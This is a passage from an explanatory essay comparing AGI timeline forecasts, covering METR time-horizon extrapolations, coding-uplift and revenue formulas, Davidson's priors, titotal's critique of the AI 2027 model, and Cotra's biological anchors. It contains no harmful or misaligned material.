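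The formula makes it easy to convert errors in the data into months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. In the formula, a 10% error in the doubling time changes the time to reach a one-year threshold by about 2 months. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between one person's speed and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 4 months each way in the formula. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

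Mistakes in the statistics have mattered less so far. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting an error in its curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which delays the projected date of reaching any threshold by little more than a month. But METR also found that its results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as models approached the top of its task set.

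Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a more basic assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming its shape. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula treats all doublings alike, so a model crossing the flat stretch would appear to improve faster than it did. Today's models are well past 30 minutes, so a forecast depends on whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, between 27 hours and a year.

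METR has few tasks long enough to find out. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Many of the longest have only estimated times because nobody has done them under timed conditions. Replacing the estimates would be slow, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. The shortage of long tasks had already made measurements much less precise by the spring. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the current pace, a forecast that starts from the low end reaches a given threshold 13 months later than one that starts from the high end.

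November's longer tasks help with this, but METR's warning that capability is getting harder to measure also concerns the kind of work being tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI had found a similar divide when it looked for acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward a model for correct ones. METR does report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month doubling time is for tasks that can be checked.

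A forecaster who cares about other work therefore needs another starting point. METR's earlier comparison across fields found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. That gap is five to seven doublings, which would take 19 to 24 months if growth there is equally fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison for real research work, using figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed fixed, it would delay a forecast by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. In that case the doubling time is wrong as well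 as the starting point, and the delay is longer for more distant thresholds.

### Extending coding uplift

By August 2026 the developers of the AI Futures Model had grown dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or "whether any finite value would" be enough. They preferred to use coding uplift among software engineers at the leading companies instead, and built it into the full model. They also published a version with three inputs, which they consider the best simple model for the purpose.

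An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the formula follows the gain, uplift minus 1:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecast is therefore May 2028, counting from August 2026. The next table changes one input at a time.

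| Inputs | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift needed 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift is the least troublesome of the three. The full model gives 32 in the median case, but the developers reduced it to 20 because the model ignores that people can also use AI in ways that get coding done less efficiently. Going back to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast. By contrast, serious people have proposed time horizon thresholds that are many doublings apart.

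But the switch has moved much of the guesswork to the present value. A time horizon comes from a published test, and the developers concede that it is easier to measure than uplift. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had to choose between sources as far apart as a METR study with estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. Because the formula uses the gain (uplift minus 1), small differences between values near 1 have a large effect. An uplift of 1.2 is only 40% lower than an uplift of 2, but the gain is a fifth as large, which makes the forecast date a year later. Newer reports give much higher values. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions that Anthropic staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12. That figure covers research labour in general, so it doesn't strictly belong in this formula, but with the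 other inputs unchanged it would put the forecast date less than four months away.

The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from one unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The developers corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out when Anthropic's longer trend would have predicted, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that growth was slower.

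It is reasonable to reject the survey's level but use its growth rate, because a constant exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate. If staff always reported three times the true gain, the true uplift would have risen from about 1.08 to 2, and the gain would still have grown twelvefold. But the survey would overstate the growth rate if the exaggeration increased over time, which might well happen if employees were becoming more excited about AI.

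For Kokotajlo, at least, the three-input formula gave a date close to the full model's. His final median in August, which combined several versions of the full model with a slight adjustment, was November 2027, six months earlier than the formula's answer. His co-authors had later medians, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

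### Extending revenue

The August update added a third quantity, the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Companies count revenue carefully, and customers have good reason not to pay for abilities that AI lacks. The developers found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that the index was rising by 15 points a year. Simple extrapolation therefore implies that revenue would grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years.

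They expected growth to slow soon, so they chose medians of five- to sevenfold a year instead of that rate. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. If that were a hundred times today's revenue, the wait would be 2 years at tenfold growth, 2.4 years at sevenfold and 2.9 at fivefold. Raising the threshold another tenfold would add between 1 and 1.4 years.

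Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability than the other two quantities. It can rise because a company assigns more of its computing power to customers or improves its margins, even if its AI is no more capable. The developers adjusted for this intuitively when they chose their inputs, and gave the most weight to uplift.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue produced similar dates for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, which makes the agreement more impressive. But he chose all three thresholds with the same general picture of how close AI was to replacing programmers. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his inputs for it.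 With only three inputs, others can spot tuning more easily, but the forecaster can also more easily predict the effect of each choice.

### A formula without a trend

One can forecast AGI without a threshold or a growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson asked what chance this person should give AGI in the years ahead. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same task.

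The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Here, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance starts out equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, that is 1 in 66, and the chance of at least one success in the following 16 years is 20%.

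Davidson thought this far too high. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of success in the first year, as if a new field had even odds of building AGI by 1957. Davidson replaced it with *p*, a first-year chance that the forecaster chooses. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures becomes 1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *N* years cancels almost every term and leaves:

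chance of AGI in the next *N* years = *N* ÷ (1/*p* + *n* + *N* − 1)

The formula reproduces Davidson's published results. With *n* = 64 and *N* = 16, setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's 20%. Setting *p* to 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 gives 1.5%, 4.2% and 8.9%, where Davidson reported 1%, 4% and 9%. Updated to 70 years of failure and ten years ahead, the formula gives 2.6% for *p* = 1/300 and 5.6% for *p* = 1/100.

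The forecast depends almost entirely on the value of *p*. Davidson chose it by considering comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favoured the range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The 70 years of failure change the forecast surprisingly little. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of success within ten years was 3.2% at the start and is 2.6% now. Someone who thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. A forecaster can get a much lower answer only by assuming more pessimism in 1956, and no later evidence can show whether that pessimism was justified.

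The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a year of work by a researcher, and 15% when it was an increase in the compute used for the largest AI systems. The last two are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of compute were growing so fast that many trials would fit into the period. Davidson used intuition to weight these three estimates and the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs that seemed plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

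These low percentages don't contradict the forecasts for 2027 or 2028. Davidson meant the result as a prior, a starting probability for people to update with other evidence, and the formula deliberately excludes what is known about AI's abilities. METR's measurements provide a great deal of that evidence. The formula is useful because it shows how much of a confident forecast has to come from such evidence.

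### Choosing what to extend

The algebra in each of these formulas is exact, but the date or probability depends on a threshold, a steady trend or a prior that somebody chose. The forecaster also has to choose which quantity to use first, and this choice doesn't appear among the inputs.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) compared several simple forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. A forecast based on Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI had automated gave late 2027. Another method, which tracked how much research speed increased with each point on the capabilities index, gave December 2027 if staff reports of uplift were accurate, and July if there had been no meaningful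 automation a year earlier. Assuming exponential growth in the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028.

The authors published the whole set, so readers can see the spread of about a year. A forecaster who published only one of them would have a short formula with every input visible. That forecaster could still make the date most of a year earlier by switching from reported uplift to research taste, without changing any input that readers had seen.

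## The case against relying on unvalidated models

Full models and short formulas both produce dates, and people may change careers or write policy because of them. Some critics think nobody should do that until someone has shown that the method works. In June 2025, a computational physicist with the pen name titotal published the most detailed argument for this view, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the code behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast.

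titotal's standard comes from physics. Before anyone acts on a model's predictions, it should have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data". A conceptual justification would be a well-understood account of what drives AI progress, from which the equations follow. Empirical validation means checking the output against measurements. Without either, a forecaster can still run a model thousands of times, but the range of results shows only what the forecaster guessed.

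titotal doesn't mind rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to treating one as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it, which titotal had seen people do. titotal also declined to offer a rival date, because turning shaky beliefs into another precise forecast would "only cement overconfidence".

### Errors in the *AI 2027* code

The forecast used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extrapolated METR's time horizons to a guessed threshold, then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research. The authors preferred a more complicated method, which started with scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and added several guessed delays. Both methods drew most of their inputs from probability distributions.

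The model gave two inputs single values instead of distributions. Every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had clear error bars. The authors also gave about 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They fixed that reduction at 10% in all of those simulations, and titotal found no explanation for this figure.

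The fixed 10% matters much more than the fixed starting point. If the starting horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by one doubling, or about 4.5 months. Changing the 10% to 5% would delay reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold by more than a year, before accounting for AI's help. Lifland added uncertainty about the 10% in an update that appeared while titotal was finishing the critique.

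titotal found a worse problem by running the simulation backwards. Equations that describe how AI speeds up research should also give sensible values for the recent past. For 2022 they gave a research speed of about 0.6, where 1 is the speed without AI. Taken literally, AI tools were slowing researchers down by 40%. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

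The cause was the coding error that had made the median forecast nine months too early. About six months later, the AI Futures Project admitted in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it would have noticed the error if it had run this test before publishing. This strongly supports titotal's standard. Anyone could have checked the forecast against 2022 without collecting new data, even though nobody can yet check whether it is right about superhuman AI. The group's next model starts in 2012, so the developers can compare its early years with what happened.

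A published graph showed time horizons rising ever faster up to 2027, but its line didn't come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%, and Lifland told titotal that the line was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the forecast. When new OpenAI models landed near the line, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, both posted this as early support for the forecast. The graph's first version also put one AI model at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors said those two had time horizons too short to be meaningful, but they kept GPT-3.5, at 8 seconds.

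The authors apologised and said that Lifland had meant to plot a real simulation but ran out of time. They also found another bug in the line. They argued, though, that the mistake had understated their case. The model's central path was lower than the line in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date if compared with that path. They may be right about the date, but results far above a model's path are also evidence against that path, and people who read those posts had no way of knowing that the model hadn't been tested.

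For RE-Bench, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. This required guessing the highest possible score, because early data can't show where an S-curve will level off. When titotal fitted a curve without that guess, it levelled off at almost exactly the score AI had already reached. The write-up's curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, but the code instead used ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

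titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after learning that a table in the write-up did list the ranges. The authors replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and that Lifland thought it showed too little uncertainty. It is hard to fault that adjustment on titotal's own principles, since it stretched a one-year range to more than five years. The problem was that a reader who saw the fitted curve would naturally think that the data had set the date. The authors have since clarified the write-up and dropped RE-Bench from their models, agreeing that the step had little point.

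Much of the rest of this method consisted of guesses about future AI. titotal added up the central estimates and got about 18 months for growth in time horizons, then 24.5 months of guessed delays for the abilities AI would still need to become a superhuman coder. One of these guesses assumed a doubling time of 3 months, but in the superexponential version of the model the doubling time had already fallen to 1.2 months by that stage. The authors conceded that the two might be inconsistent.

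titotal warned that an unjustified complication makes it easier to overfit, or to end up "smuggling in the answer you want". Overfitting is the lesser danger here, because the authors guessed most of the inputs instead of fitting them to METR's 11 data points. But if its own authors can miss a contradiction between two of their guesses, readers are unlikely to notice when several guesses lean the same way.

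### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project had offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It then fixed the bugs and made the improvements that the two had suggested, added a few smaller changes of its own, and recalculated the simpler method with Lifland's inputs.

| Superhuman coder, simpler method | As published | After all changes |
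|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | about 55% | about 30% |

The median wait, counted from publication in April 2025, rose from 28 months to 55. Fixing the bug that titotal found added nine of the 27 extra months.

The authors consider this a substantial change that does not undermine their main claim. They had argued that a superhuman coder could plausibly arrive in 2027, and a 30% chance is still plausible. They also consider corrections of this size normal in a young field, citing the roughly ten-year shift in the date from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Kokotajlo had also disputed a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whose median estimate for the cost of running transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above the cost of running GPT-4.

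But if such errors are normal, readers should expect more of them in the next model, and its published range won't account for them. titotal similarly called the wide ranges in *AI 2027* "severe underestimates of the uncertainty involved". The authors agreed to some extent, and said that they also allow for uncertainty outside the model. Lifland's own median in April 2025 was 2030, well after the August 2027 that this method gave with his inputs. By not adopting the model's date as his own, he avoided much of the error that would have misled a reader who took it at face value.

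AGI forecasts may not be able to meet titotal's standard in full. The authors think a model's fit with the past should not count for too much, since METR's record is a single noisy trend combined from three sets of tasks. titotal's own work supports them, because two of titotal's curves matched that record about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Comparing a model with past data can therefore expose a bad model, as it did here, but it doesn't show that a model that fits has the right date.

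The conceptual half of the standard is just as hard to meet, because researchers have no agreed theory of AI progress. Critics and forecasters can apparently agree about every bug in a model and still disagree about the date. The forecasters accepted that their reasons for superexponential growth were underdeveloped in April 2025, but after more thought they decided they should have given it more weight. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved earlier again, partly because of new data from METR.

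### Drawing the curve by hand

titotal wanted better evidence for the mathematics. dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, asked what the mathematics was contributing in the first place.

If forecasters make up the inputs to a formal model, their forecast still depends on made-up numbers, as it would if they had thought hard and guessed without a model. People find the model harder to argue with, but the mathematics just makes it less obvious what those numbers mean.

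dynomight thinks simulation is worth the trouble when the thing being forecast follows well-understood rules and those rules have complicated results. Global temperature qualifies, because scientists understand most of the physics and nobody could work through all the interactions in their head. The number of countries with nuclear weapons doesn't. A simulation would have to cover the politics of the whole world, and an error anywhere could ruin it. dynomight would have more faith in a skilled forecaster who noticed that the number had risen by nine in 80 years, took 18 as a starting guess for 2105, and adjusted from there.

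The simpler *AI 2027* method lacks both features. Nobody knows the rules that govern time horizons, and the method basically forecasts how fast one number rises, with no separate variables for money, compute or algorithmic progress. So dynomight plotted METR's 80% horizons, drew 50 curves that seemed plausible, and counted how many had crossed each threshold by a given year.

| Threshold | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Curves that cross by 2050 |
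|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| One year | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| Ten years | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

This method's great merit is that nobody could mistake the curves for measurements, but even this table is easy to misread. The 10th percentile is earlier for ten years than for one year. That would be impossible if it covered all 50 curves, since each has to pass one year first, so the percentiles must leave out the curves that never cross. The ten-year median of 2037.7 therefore describes about half the curves. Someone who saw the median alone would think the chance of crossing by then was 50%, but only about 27% of the full set had crossed.

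Hand-drawn curves also can't show what follows from an assumption. In Davidson's model, more careful modelling of investment lengthened the forecast wait for AGI, and letting AI automate research then more than halved it. Someone drawing a curve by hand is unlikely to have produced those changes. The group's December 2025 model, which has separate inputs for compute, coding labour and research taste, has the complicated behaviour that dynomight found missing from the earlier one. But it meets only half of dynomight's test, because its rules are still poorly understood, especially for research done without people.

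dynomight wasn't arguing that AGI is far away. Someone who accepts that a one-year horizon would mean AGI is close should expect it soon unless progress slows, and flaws in the *AI 2027* equations are no reason to expect a slowdown. In dynomight's view the mathematics had made the forecast look weaker than it was, by giving critics so many technicalities to attack.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong agreed that a forecaster who guesses inputs that strongly affect the result might as well draw the graph by hand, but didn't trust hand-drawn trends either. The commenter thought AGI was not yet an engineering problem because researchers still lacked some necessary theoretical insights, and that no trend line could predict when they would find them. On this view, the best available forecast is a "memoryless" distribution, in which the chance of success each year stays the same however long people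 have waited. If that chance were 5%, for example, the median remaining wait would be about 13.5 years, both at the start and after ten years without success.

This objection is more fundamental than complaints about code, because debugging would not answer it. But the forecaster still has to guess the yearly chance, and the commenter admitted that it was an intuitive judgement that insights are missing. METR's trend has also continued for more than a year since then, which is some evidence that developers do not yet need a new idea.

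A forecaster who is unsure which of the two views is right can give weight to both. One reader of the AI Futures Project's reply, an AI safety researcher, thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would take at least one more breakthrough. If the chance of needing a breakthrough were 50%, and the same were true for the superhuman coder, the corrected 30% chance for 2027 would fall to about 15%, plus some allowance for the breakthrough arriving in time.

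Sceptics who draw a curve also need to validate it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and made a cautious forecast. The next AI model released exceeded that forecast.

### Plans that don't depend on a date

titotal's practical advice is to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. The authors replied that they would generally give the same advice, but that nobody can follow it without some idea of the probabilities.

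Lifland's example is a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. They might put the chance of AGI during the course at 10% and decide to go anyway. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to choose. Ignoring AGI as too speculative amounts to assuming that it is far away, while avoiding any costly commitment amounts to assuming that it may be close. Appealing to "extreme uncertainty" doesn't resolve the choice, because the phrase could mean an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives 0.3% during a three-year course, or it could mean giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, which could make the chance many times higher.

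Lifland is right that the choice depends on a probability, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the degree leaves the student one unit better off if AGI comes after the course and four units worse off if it comes during the course. Law school is then worthwhile if the chance of AGI during the course is below 20%. Estimates of 1% and 10% lead to the same choice, as do estimates of 30% and 55%. If the course ended in 2027, a student with these payoffs could have ignored the correction to the *AI 2027* model, because the estimates before and after it were both above 20%.

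Some of titotal's advice works over an even wider range of forecasts. Most people shouldn't spend their pensions early whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 5% or 50%. The advice is least useful when the best plan for an early date is a bad plan for a late one. A defender of the forecast who works on AI governance gave the example of someone starting a career in the field. It makes sense for that person to go into state-level policy or work with the current administration at once if AGI is a few years away, but to spend years building expertise if it is 30 years away. Doing a little of each might be a poor plan in either case, so the choice depends on how likely each date is and how much is at stake.

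### Whether a flawed model is better than none

The authors' main defence is that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland has found his explicit models far better than his earlier, more intuitive estimates. The defender who works on governance argued more strongly that a person who won't act on a bad model will act on an unstated one that nobody has validated either, such as the belief that it is usually best to stay in one's current job. This defender also thought that far more people were underreacting to AI than overreacting, and that rigorous forecasts might arrive too late to be useful.

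titotal, too, has strong opinions without a validated model behind them. The critique ends with a few things titotal is confident about, including that a "software-only singularity" won't work, meaning runaway progress in which AI improves its own software without needing more hardware. If unvalidated equations are a poor basis for a decision, an unvalidated verdict on self-improvement isn't obviously a better one.

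In a forum discussion of the critique, another commenter replied that a poor formal model can be worse than no formal model, and gave two examples. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. European politicians used the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* to argue for austerity in the 2010s. The paper became much less convincing after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error that had left several countries out of an average. Without these models, people would still have had opinions about Soviet growth and public debt, but they might have held them less confidently.

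Adding a model to intuition does no harm if people give the model only as much weight as it deserves. Lifland did roughly that when he chose a later date than his model produced. In the economic examples, by contrast, people trusted a formal result more than the evidence justified. Another participant in the same discussion suggested using many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the *AI 2027* model very little weight. That seems a better use of a flawed model than adopting its date or discarding it, though someone still has to choose the weights.

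The authors also compare their scenario to war games about Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare although nobody can predict how such a war would go. The comparison works better for the scenario than for the timelines model, because officers use war games to find out what they would do if war came, not to calculate the year it would start.

How much weight people give a forecast depends on which parts of it they see. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. Its authors point out that the scenario went viral and the timelines model didn't, but that means most of the audience saw a story with a year in its title and not the guesses behind it, which were in a supplement. The website mentioned hundreds of reviewers, but one of the authors later wrote on LessWrong that almost none of them had looked at the timelines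 write-up, and that it had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang objected to how prominently *AI 2027* displayed its authors' credentials in forecasting and research. Huang thought this created an illusion about the near future, especially for the majority of people who hadn't thought much about AI. *AI 2027* did include some warnings. Its front page called predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task", and the graph at the top of its timelines supplement included another group's forecast with a median of 2032. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but at publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was later still. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

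Lifland had considered a plainer warning in June 2025, when critics first asked for one. He hesitated because he thought it might lead outsiders to dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he acknowledged this could be motivated reasoning. He had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for not making their guesswork clear, and admitted he might be a hypocrite. One forum commenter argued that readers always ignore caveats, no matter how many there are. Another replied that they would have found the uncertainty harder to ignore if the title had been "AI 2027–2047".

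## How much computation would AGI need?

Nobody can measure how much computation AGI needs until somebody builds it. Cotra's biological anchors report, commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to estimate the amount. Many newer forecasts use benchmark thresholds instead, but Cotra's report dates from 2020, so others have had six years to compare its inputs with events. They disagree about which input was wrong.

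Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI whose copies would together count as transformative AI. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then how quickly better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable.

### Six estimates from biology

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra estimated how much computation went into making one. That could mean the computation in one person's childhood, in all of evolution, or something in between. The table gives the median requirement under each of her anchors, taken from a visual summary by Epoch AI. The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor describes the route that needs the least computation, as listed in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of her report.

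| Anchor | Assumption | FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person does up to the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
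| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Developers repeat the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even the anchors ask for too little | higher | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, which would make the forecast somewhat later.

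The lifetime figure multiplies the speed of the brain by the time it takes to grow up. The brain probably performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though reasonable estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Over a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what was used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the figure to 10²⁸ because machines tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She still gave it little weight, since it implied a fair chance that developers in 2020 could already have trained a transformative model.

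Cotra estimated evolution's total computation by multiplying the time since the first neurons (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at once (about 10²⁰) and the operations each performs per second (10⁵). The last number is for a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that other animals barely change the total. The genome anchor treats human DNA as a compact program that evolution found for building a brain. Alexander noted that a Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours, so genome size looks like a poor guide to intelligence.

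The neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight between them, and Cotra derived them in steps:

1. An AI with 2020 methods would need about ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience.
2. A network of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable values. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹.
3. Judging by how smaller networks learn, it would need about 10¹³ training examples.
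4. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra worked with probability distributions instead of single values, and hers centred on about ten times that.

This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP × training horizon in seconds

The training horizon is how much experience a network has to process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the difficulty of finished tasks. The training horizon is about a second for predicting the next word of a text and might be ten years for founding a company. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds and named this as the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the technical reviewers also found it the most contentious part.

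The amount of computation needed depends heavily on whether people can break long tasks into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, an AI that has learned to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever training on whole essays. Developments since 2020 provide some evidence for the shorter horizons and against the long-horizon anchor. Today's language models learned much of what they know by predicting the next word, with reinforcement learning added later, and they can do programming tasks that take people many hours. However, this doesn't show how far the same approach will go.

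### From a requirement to a date

If training AGI took 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods, the training run would have cost about $10 quadrillion in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. By 2040, each trend would cut the cost about 256-fold, and together they would reduce it to about $150 billion. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040. The training run would therefore become affordable around 2040.

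Larger compute requirements point to later dates. Cotra also capped how far each trend could go. Combining all the anchors gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In her sensitivity analysis, plausible medians ranged from 2040 to 2080.

Alexander tested the model in 2022 by changing several inputs together. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, slowed both economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and made methods improve faster. The median moved to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But most of his changes delayed the date, while the faster improvement in methods brought it forward, so they partly cancelled out. He would have had to change the rate of improvement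 in methods alone to see how much it mattered.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, the earliest median that the report had called plausible. She gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her estimate changed mainly because she lowered the bar for what the model had to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all scientific work, but she came to think that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon develop the other capabilities. A model that automates AI research might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short training horizons more plausible.

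She also found that the report had understated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in her original forecast, that error amounts to a little under two years of growth. She expected methods and hardware to improve faster than the report had assumed, because investment in research was growing and AI itself might help.

### Whether biology bears on the question

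The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought corrections of this sort missed the point. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that brains and evolution give no useful information about how much compute AGI will take.

Yudkowsky argued by analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that neurons and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details, which is no reason to expect the amounts to match.

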